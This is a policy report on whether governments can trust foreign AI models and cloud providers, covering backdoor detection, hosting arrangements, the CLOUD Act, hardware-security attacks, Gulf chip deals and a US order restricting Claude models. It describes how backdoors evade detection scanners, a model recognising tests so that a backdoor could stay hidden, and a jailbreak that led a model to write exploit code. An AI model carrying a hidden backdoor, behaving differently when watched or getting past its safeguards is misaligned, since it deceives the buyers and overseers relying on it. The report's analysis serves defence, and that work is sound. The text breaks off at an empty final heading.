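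CAISI is an awkward judge for foreign buyers. Its mandate, set out under its new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes both assessing "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems and guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Taken literally, that is also a reason for allies to avoid American models. The measurements may still be sound, and other governments can repeat many of the tests because the Chinese models are open-weight.

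### Have American models had the same scrutiny?

Buyer states have tested American models extensively for dangerous abilities but hardly at all for backdoors that serve the supplier state. Until 2026, the published work of Britain's AI Security Institute covered only American systems, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the institute. But much of this testing examines whether a criminal or terrorist could misuse a model, and a model could pass such tests and still contain a backdoor.

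Governments have mostly looked for political distortion in Chinese models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, Just Security reports. Taiwan's National Security Bureau examined five Chinese models and warned that they could write code for attacking networks, according to The Hacker News (2025). No buyer state appears to have published a similar study of whether American models serve some foreign customers worse than others.

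CrowdStrike's results for Western models don't fill this gap. Those models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, but CrowdStrike chose most of the political details in its prompts because they are sensitive in Beijing. An ally could repeat the experiment with subjects that are sensitive in Washington. Denmark, for example, could compare the code an American model writes for a Greenlandic ministry with what it writes for a football club. At an assumed three cents a response, 30,250 prompts would cost about $900. The study would detect a broad bias but would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

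Without such studies, a buyer comparing published reports will find more about the political faults of Chinese models, partly because more governments have looked for them. The lack of studies is not evidence that American models have backdoors. The Just Security article proposes regular joint assessments by allied governments, with the same standards for American and foreign models. These would help if the allies could choose the tests and publish the results for American models too.

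### Detection tools in 2026

IARPA's TrojAI programme, announced in 2019, was the largest public attempt to detect model backdoors. Researchers built large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). The programme's final report (Reese et al., January 2026) describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the inspector has clean examples for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious change in behaviour to an input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues think it was probably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computing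 power than weight analysis.

The contests did not produce a detection rate that a buyer could apply to a new model. NIST, which ran the public leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset on which it was tested. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Reese and colleagues judge that today's large language models accept so many possible inputs, and new triggers are so subtle, that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

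The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that detects such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but the buyer still can't tell whether anyone intended it. Removing a backdoor is also unreliable, because retraining can weaken it without eliminating it.

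Microsoft offered a more practical tool for language models in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research behind a scanner for open-weight models. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner takes advantage of the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor:

1. It prompts the model to repeat text that it has memorised from training.
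2. It searches that text for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It feeds promising fragments back to the model and measures whether they capture an unusual share of its attention or change its output.
4. It ranks the likeliest triggers for a person to check.

AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. The scanner also recovered working triggers from five of six models trained to write vulnerable code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

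The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, according to The Hacker News (2026). The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, according to The Biggish's *Microsoft scanner detects LLM backdoors via three behavioral signals, low false positives*. DeepSeek-R1 is almost 50 times the size of the largest of these. The 88% figure also applies to backdoors that were not designed to evade this scanner, and an intelligence agency could study the published method and revise its backdoor until the scanner missed it.

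Suppose a ministry thinks a model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.6%. But if an attacker would have designed the backdoor to escape the scanner, the chance stays close to 5%. The scan is cheap enough to be worth doing in either case, but buyers can't assume that their cloud company has done it. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it hosts but doesn't sell directly, which include open-weight Chinese models.

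### Frozen weights and hosted models

The ministry with 10,000 AI servers uses both kinds of model. It can copy the open-weight model, record the copy's digital fingerprint and check that the fingerprint never changes. Its analysts can study the copy for years, apply new detection tools as they appear and share findings with other countries that have identical files. Kristopher Reese, who managed the TrojAI programme, told the defence communications association AFCEA that the programme's detection teams had assumed access to the weights.

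Even with that access, a small agency might have to rent machines to test a model as large as Kimi K3. Anzen Research, a small auditing group, puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would not fit in the memory of two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips apiece. As with firmware, a matching fingerprint shows only that the ministry has the publisher's version, not that this version is free of backdoors.

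The ministry can test only the answers the hosted model gives that day, because the vendor could replace the model that night or give one customer a different version under the same name. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the Chinese company's online service might give different results. Anzen Research found that some of its results for Kimi K3 changed several-fold with the configuration, and that some reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. It also found that the model almost always recognised that it was being tested, which a backdoor could use to stay hidden.

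A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that a buyer's chance of finding a backdoor depends heavily on access. The company trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts failed. Buyers of open-weight models usually get the weights without the training data, so their chances are probably between those of the two groups.

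A contract could require the host to keep one dated version available and give notice before changing it. The ministry could then send a fixed set of prompts every day and look for shifts in the answers. This would catch a careless or broad change, but not a new backdoor whose trigger is not among the prompts. The contract also would not stop a government order. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted two hosted Claude models to American citizens in June 2026. Freezing the version would also leave the ministry with an ageing model, the problem the US appeals court raised about Claude.

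### Limiting the damage from a backdoor nobody finds

Because detection is unreliable, Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A buyer can add small random changes to each input so that a precisely made trigger no longer works. But the buyer must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and an attacker who expects this defence can make a trigger that survives it. Further training might also erase a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

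A buyer that commissions its own model can also supply the random numbers for training and demand mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed method. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also works only if the buyer already knows which method and data to specify, and most governments pay AI companies partly for that knowledge.

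The ministry can protect itself more cheaply by limiting what a triggered model could do. It can keep the open-weight model off outside networks, so that a trigger in one document cannot make the model send other documents abroad. A separate tool, preferably from another supplier, can check any code the model writes before anyone runs it. The ministry could also give a sample of intelligence reports to an unrelated model and have an analyst read those on which the two models disagree. The models could still share a backdoor if both were trained on the same poisoned web pages, or if one was trained on the other's answers.

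## Can a cloud customer shut out the provider and its government?

The company that hosts a ministry's AI model can read what the ministry sends to the model, and the company's government can order it to hand over that data. Cloud providers respond to this concern with legal measures, such as setting up local subsidiaries and pledging to fight orders in court, and with encryption, which should leave them no readable data to hand over.

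### What the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand

In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The act added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), that requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States.

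The act covers companies that offer communications, storage or computing to customers, including the big cloud providers. Global Data Review (2019) notes that it applies to any such company under US jurisdiction, which can include some based abroad. A European provider with an American branch may therefore fall under it.

What counts as control is hard to determine. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the act does not define the phrase. In other disputes over documents, some US courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain them, and others whether it could get them in practice. An American parent that owns its European subsidiary outright would often meet either test. Google would be much less likely to meet them for S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that runs Google's software in France, because Google owns only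 5% of S3NS and has no vote.

The act did not create a new kind of order. It extended the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets a different hurdle for each kind of data:

- For the contents of emails or files, investigators need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime.
- For records such as who wrote to whom, they need a court order, which a judge can grant on weaker evidence.
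- For a subscriber's name and payment details, a subpoena is enough.

A judge can also forbid the provider from telling the customer. The act does not make providers decrypt data they cannot read, so the customer's protection depends largely on who holds the keys.

Under the CLOUD Act's own procedure, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that obeying would risk breaking the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018), such agreements also let the partner country seek data directly from American providers in serious criminal cases, as long as it does not target Americans.

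Without an agreement, a provider can still appeal to comity, the courts' practice of weighing another country's laws and interests. The act leaves that argument open but does not specify how much weight judges should give it. A French ministry's provider would be in this weaker position unless the EU concluded an agreement. Talks on one opened in 2019.

### Section 702 after its repeal

A warrant for evidence of a crime is poorly suited to spying on an ally's ministry. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act worked better for that purpose. It allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and with "the compelled assistance of U.S. companies", in the words of Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). The target did not have to be suspected of a crime.

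According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing Section 702 targets and handling what the agencies collected. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviewed the rules and could approve the programme for up to a year. The government then sent directives to companies, and no judge approved individual targets.

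The law expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Surveillance continues under existing orders, which remain valid until their own expiry dates. The court last approved the programme on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that wants the law reformed, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo refused a directive during a similar gap in 2008, and the court ordered it to comply. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*.

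In November two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pressing to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the plan was to use the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. The reform that American critics want most would require a warrant before officials search the collected messages for information about Americans, which would not protect a foreign ministry.

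Even permanent repeal would help an allied government only a little. Agencies would have to ask the court for an order against each target and show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. The surveillance act counts every foreign government, and every part of one, as a foreign power, so a Danish or Japanese ministry would meet that test.

### What the companies told French lawmakers

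On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two Microsoft France executives. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. A senator asked whether Carniaux could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's permission. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said he could not, but added that this had never happened. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded, but "if we are compelled, we provide the data".

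Carniaux was only describing what the law requires of any American company. His answer mattered because Microsoft had been promoting storage inside the EU to European governments.

A second inquiry, by the lower house, put Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) under oath together on 13 May 2026. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), contains the most specific public answers so far on actual disclosures:

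| Company | Disclosures it reported | Would it obey a US order after losing in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None from European public bodies; one involving a private company in three years | Did not answer yes or no |
| AWS | None to the US government from businesses or governments outside the United States | Called the question hypothetical |
| Google | Gave only a range, from 0 to 500, for surveillance act requests | Said it obeys judges in every country where it operates |

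The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked the obedience question three times and took the silence of Microsoft and AWS as a yes.

The sworn denials are some evidence, and all three companies would suffer if a leak contradicted them, but they don't rule out secret disclosures. An intelligence order would normally go to headquarters with a secrecy instruction, and staff in Paris might never hear of it. Google's witness said as much about his own French colleagues. AWS's witness said that its count of zero included secret requests. This puzzled the committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, who asked why Congress had passed the CLOUD Act if it produced nothing. The figures also cover only disclosures a company knowingly made, so they would exclude data taken by tapping cables or breaking into systems.

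Microsoft promised to contest every request and said it had once won a case in US federal court over an order issued under a surveillance act. Contesting an order may delay or narrow it, but the judge can still uphold it.

### Four arrangements compared

Customers who don't want to rely on a lawsuit can change who runs the system or who holds the encryption keys. The table compares four common arrangements but does not cover hidden access.

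| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can stop the service | How long it runs without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre of a US company, such as AWS's European Sovereign Cloud | AWS, wherever its technical barriers fail | AWS, which promises 12 months' notice | AWS names no limit; its European staff have the source code |
| Customer-held keys on a US company's cloud | The customer; possibly the provider while the system is using the data | The provider | As long as the cloud underneath |
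| Local operator running US software, such as S3NS or Bleu | The operator | The operator; the US company can end updates | S3NS: 12 months, on Thales's promise. Bleu: some half-years, on Microsoft's estimate |
| Disconnected installation, such as Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer and its contractors on site | The customer; the vendor can refuse updates and parts | Until an unrepaired flaw, a failed part or an expired licence stops it |

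**A local data centre** does the least to shut out the provider and its government. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, open in Germany since January 2026, offers a stronger version. AWS told the Assemblée nationale that this cloud is physically separate from its others, that only European staff run it, and that it could keep operating if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS's engineers in Europe have a copy of all the source code. AWS also cited a Dutch justice ministry study that judged an interruption unlikely.

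These measures protect well against a cut cable, but less well against an order to the American parent company. Separating the networks doesn't determine whether the European managers would defy their owner, or whether they could pay staff and buy servers if they did. Latombe asked AWS to explain in writing what would happen if Washington told it to stop providing the service, and whether its contracts covered a government taking over the buildings.

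**Customer-held keys** protect stored files. The customer keeps the key in a tamper-resistant device, and the provider stores only encrypted data. Many customers have weaker protection without realising it. Microsoft and AWS both said they encrypt all stored data by default, but by default the provider also manages the keys. The encryption then protects the data from thieves but not from a court order to the provider. Neither company could say what share of customers hold their own keys. A customer that holds its own key loses its data if it loses the key, and the provider can still close its account.

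**A local operator** is a company that stands between the customer and the American supplier. Google leaves each new version of its software on a quarantine server, and Thales, which can read the source code, decides whether to install it in S3NS. Google's witness said Google cannot see what happens after that. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software in France, and Delos, a subsidiary of SAP, was set up to do the same for German public bodies. At the time of the hearing, S3NS had France's SecNumCloud label and Bleu was still waiting for it.

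The legal barrier is real because Washington would have to give orders to a French company, but the technical barrier is weaker because the operator still depends on American updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates fail. Chatelain quoted an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other specialists put it at 24 hours. Microsoft's technology director, Philippe Limantour, replied that a real attack needs a chain of ten or more small steps and that defenders can block any of them. Chatelain and Limantour can both be right, but even if the servers ran for the full year, a ministry might not want to keep its secrets on them after the first month.

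**A disconnected installation** shuts out the provider and its government most fully. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency chose Google's air-gapped cloud, which has no link to Google or the internet, for its analysis and training centre in Poland. Google's witness said that a system with no connection cannot be disconnected. Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure Local, on servers that the customer owns. Even under a government order, Google cannot read data on a machine it cannot reach, provided that support staff do not carry data out and the software contains no hidden code that would send it out when possible. The customer needs its own engineers and gets new AI models late.

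### Why AI needs readable data

Encryption works well for stored files because they can stay encrypted until someone needs them, but an AI model has to calculate with the data it receives. The chip turns each word of a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, and the results are meaningless if those numbers are scrambled. The decryption key therefore has to be available wherever the model runs, which on a hosted service is the provider's machine.

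Homomorphic encryption gets around this by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt, but it is far too slow for a large language model. AWS told the French deputies that it had no widely available service of this kind, and Microsoft said its protection relies on hardware.

That hardware approach is confidential computing. The chip sets aside a protected area, decrypts the data only inside it and scrambles everything that leaves for the memory modules. The provider's administrators control the rest of the machine but cannot look into this area. Before sending anything secret, the customer uses remote attestation to find out whether the area is genuine:

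1. At the factory, the chip receives a secret signing key, or a secret from which it can derive one. The chip maker issues a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a real chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs a report with the fingerprint, the random number and a new public key that belongs to this protected area.
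5. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprint against the software it expected.
6. If both match, the customer encrypts its data key with the area's public key. Only the protected area can open it, and the work begins.

A large AI model runs mostly on GPUs, so the main processor and each GPU need their own protected areas and reports. Data also has to stay encrypted as it moves between them.

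The customer never sees the chip and receives only a signed message. An ordinary computer with a valid key could send an identical message, so the arrangement depends on keeping the signing keys secret. Someone who extracts the key from a real chip can impersonate that chip, and anyone who holds the maker's master key can certify a chip that doesn't exist.

Confidential computing moves the customer's trust from the cloud company to the chip maker. This is only a limited gain for an ally worried about orders from the American government, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also American. It still helps because two companies would usually have to cooperate, with the chip maker signing a false certificate and the cloud company sending the customer's data to the false machine. AWS's version, Nitro, lacks this advantage because AWS both designs the security hardware and runs the cloud.

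### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these protections. All three required the attacker to open the server and insert a small circuit board, made from cheap parts, between the processor and one of its memory modules.

| Attack | Published | Reported cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | About $50 | Protected areas on Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory (DDR4) |
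| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | An Intel signing key, on a server with the same older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD protections on servers with current memory (DDR5), including signing keys; through them, Nvidia's protection for GPUs |

Battering RAM, a study led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a circuit board to redirect the processor's memory requests. The board behaved normally while the server started and passed its checks. When the researchers then switched on the redirection, the processor began reading and writing protected data at memory locations they controlled. This gave them the data in readable form on Intel's chips, and on AMD's it let them defeat attestation, so that an altered system could pass as a sound one.

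WireTap and TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and, for TEE.fail, a small company called Synkhronix, only recorded the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory, without changing it. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text every time. From these repeats, the researchers could work out a signing key and use it to forge attestation reports that Intel's own system accepted as genuine. TEE.fail's forged reports about the main processor also let them pass off AI work on an unprotected Nvidia GPU as protected.

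Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. They replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks, and advised customers to rely on the data centre's security. Nvidia's published description of its own protection also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

This limit is reasonable for a customer worried about burglars or remote hackers, but awkward for one worried about the provider, which owns the building. An attacker also does not need the particular server that holds the ministry's data. One signing key, taken from a second-hand chip of the right type, could be used to fake a protected machine elsewhere. The attacker would still have to get the ministry's traffic sent to that machine, but a cloud provider already controls where its customers' traffic goes.

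The researchers carried out these attacks on single machines in laboratories. A provider could not easily fit the required boards to thousands of servers without its technicians revealing it. Confidential computing still stops an administrator who tries to get in through software alone, as most insiders would.

No simple software patch removes the weakness. Battering RAM got past the firmware changes AMD made after a related attack, BadRAM, in December 2024. A proper fix must encrypt the same data in memory differently each time and detect when someone has swapped old data back in. Chip makers had dropped such safeguards from their newer designs because the safeguards reduced speed and limited how much memory a protected area could use. In late 2025, some confidential-computing companies responded with Proof of Cloud, a shared registry that links individual chips to checked data centres.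 The registry makes it easier to spot a second-hand chip running elsewhere, but customers must again trust the data centre's operator.

The sales language has changed less. In May 2026, seven months after TEE.fail, Limantour told the Assemblée nationale that hardware protections "physically and technically" prevented Microsoft from accessing a customer's key. He was referring to keys in a dedicated vault, which the three attacks did not test. But he also said the data was readable only inside the processor, and the deputies did not ask about an attacker who attaches a board to the memory modules. The EU's draft cloud law requires proof, from its second level upwards, that foreign access is impossible, so an auditor applying it would have to ask about such an attacker.

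### What the customer can check

Some of the providers' claims can face a test that the customer runs itself. Others cannot, whatever the contract says.

| Claim | What the customer can check | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| The data stays in Europe | Which region its account uses | Whether copies or logs exist elsewhere |
| Only the customer holds the key | Whether its files become unreadable when it withdraws the key | Whether the provider copied the key or the data while the system was using them |
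| The protected area runs the agreed software | The signature, the fingerprint and the chip's identity | That the maker guards its keys and nobody has opened the server |
| Only European staff run the service | Access logs, which the provider supplies | Nearly all of it |
| The provider has never handed over public-sector data | Nothing | All of it |
| The service can run for a year alone | A rehearsal, if the operator agrees to one | How safe it would be by the end |
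| The system has no outside connection | Cables, radio parts and network traffic | That support staff carry nothing out |

For the ministry with 10,000 servers, most of the useful checks are on the cluster in its own building. It can disconnect the cluster from outside networks for a month and see which functions fail. It can also set a spare server's clock forward a year to see whether a licence would expire and disable the software.

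The ministry has fewer ways to protect itself when it uses a hosted model. If the host offers attestation, the ministry should verify the reports with its own tools, because a green tick on the host's web page is only the host's claim that the check passed. It should also refuse any chip whose identity is not on a list agreed in advance. Even then, the host could physically open one of the listed servers. The ministry can reduce what a breach would expose by removing names and places from documents before sending them, and by keeping anything an ally must not read on machines it owns.

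## Do assurances hold when the supplier's government changes course?

A buyer depends on contracts, export licences and promises between governments for continued chip supplies and access to hosted models. Encryption can keep a supplier from reading a ministry's data, but it doesn't prevent the supplier's government from cutting off chips or model access. The Gulf offers some of the fullest public examples of these arrangements, because the United States has approved large sales of AI chips there on condition that the buyers protect the technology from diversion, above all to China.

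### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), under an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" (Microsoft, 2024). Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it. Each company gives security assurances to its own government. Both must meet or exceed American standards on the subjects Microsoft listed in 2025, including physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers' identities.

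Microsoft executives described the terms of the company's deal with G42 in *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. G42 must not let Chinese companies use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. It must also obey US regulations as they change, so it has agreed to rules that the US government has not yet written. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries.

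Microsoft had not published these safeguards, and some members of Congress doubted they were adequate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) released a letter to the White House from its chairman, Michael McCaul, and the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar. They asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China and wanted much stronger safeguards before any sensitive American technology went to the company. They pointed out that the UAE's national security adviser chaired G42 and that the country's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already tried to calm such fears in December 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware.

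The terms Microsoft has described protect the United States if G42 misuses American technology, but they do not protect G42 if the United States stops the sales.

### What Washington and the Gulf states promised each other

The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a press release of four short paragraphs. The United States promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Both governments promise to set up a working group within 30 days. The release gives no number of chips, no delivery dates and no way to settle disputes. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* mentions a preliminary agreement to export about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

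The UAE's promises are more specific. According to the White House account in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, added in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations would undergo regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

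In November 2025 the United States let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them. Microsoft had already obtained licences for its own data centres in the UAE, covering the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under President Biden and another 60,400 in September 2025. Much of the UAE's early computing power therefore came under an American company's control.

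Washington made its clearest promise of supply after the working group met in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". In practice, Washington decides whether the UAE has complied, because it controls the exports.

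G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it tracks every job and every token on a cluster, so that American partners can see in real time whether only authorised customers are using the chips. A location ping, by comparison, would show only roughly where a chip was. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, has called the system voluntary. It is not a backdoor, because G42 agreed to it. Its record of who runs which jobs could still be valuable to an intelligence agency, and the embassy does not say whether the American partners could see the content of the work.

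### Export rules that the supplier state can rewrite

Other terms are in public US regulations. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions and into Country Group A:5, which includes America's closest allies. Approved Emirati buyers can now receive AI chips without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that only approved entities get this treatment. A company could presumably lose it if American officials removed it from the approved list.

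The regulations also restrict whom a buyer may serve. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* explains that an advanced chip going anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Chinese companies could avoid this by renting computing power from someone else's data centre. Since 19 November 2026, the bureau's rule on remote access has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The owner of a data centre in an allied country must therefore know who its tenants are and may have to turn some away, even if its own government does not object to them.

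| Text | What is public | What the buyer must do | What the supplier state offers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft's descriptions | Meet security standards; check customers; keep Chinese firms from training AI | Nothing, because the parties are companies | Microsoft, through arbitration in London |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | A short press release and officials' summaries | Prevent diversion; accept audits; invest in the United States | Help with technology cooperation | The press release names no court or arbitrator |
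| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | The quantity and a general description of the conditions | Meet security and reporting requirements | Permission to buy up to a limit | Commerce Department |
| UAE export rule, July 2026 | The regulation | Win approval as a recipient | Easier exports to approved buyers | Commerce Department |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The regulation | Avoid unlicensed large-scale service to Chinese companies | No promise of supply | Commerce Department |

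Neither the framework's press release nor Microsoft's descriptions of its agreement contain an American promise to refrain from hidden access or to give notice before a withdrawal. The American side also holds most of the power to enforce these arrangements. Microsoft can take G42 to arbitration and Commerce can refuse a licence, but the published terms give G42 no way to make the US government deliver chips.

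### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government gave Anthropic no notice before restricting two of its models. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer networks, under the Project Glasswing programme.

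Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept working.

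The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* initially connected the order to a jailbreak posted on X. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

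Anthropic argued that this was no reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the order denied allied users a capability they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

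The administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anonymous sources suggested another motive, a fear that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. Dawn quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is true, the approval held for only three days. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order had not had an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

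### Was access to a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called this "a significant new application of export control authorities". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the department had the power.

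US export law covers sending technology abroad and also "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. The user of a hosted model never sees its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to users from listed countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from every country.

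The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to many questions, and so acquires some of the technology without seeing the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the same rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from a program to its source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

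A strong legal argument would not have helped a foreign customer much. Anthropic obeyed the order the same day, though it said it disagreed with it, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the shutdown.

### What allied institutions lost

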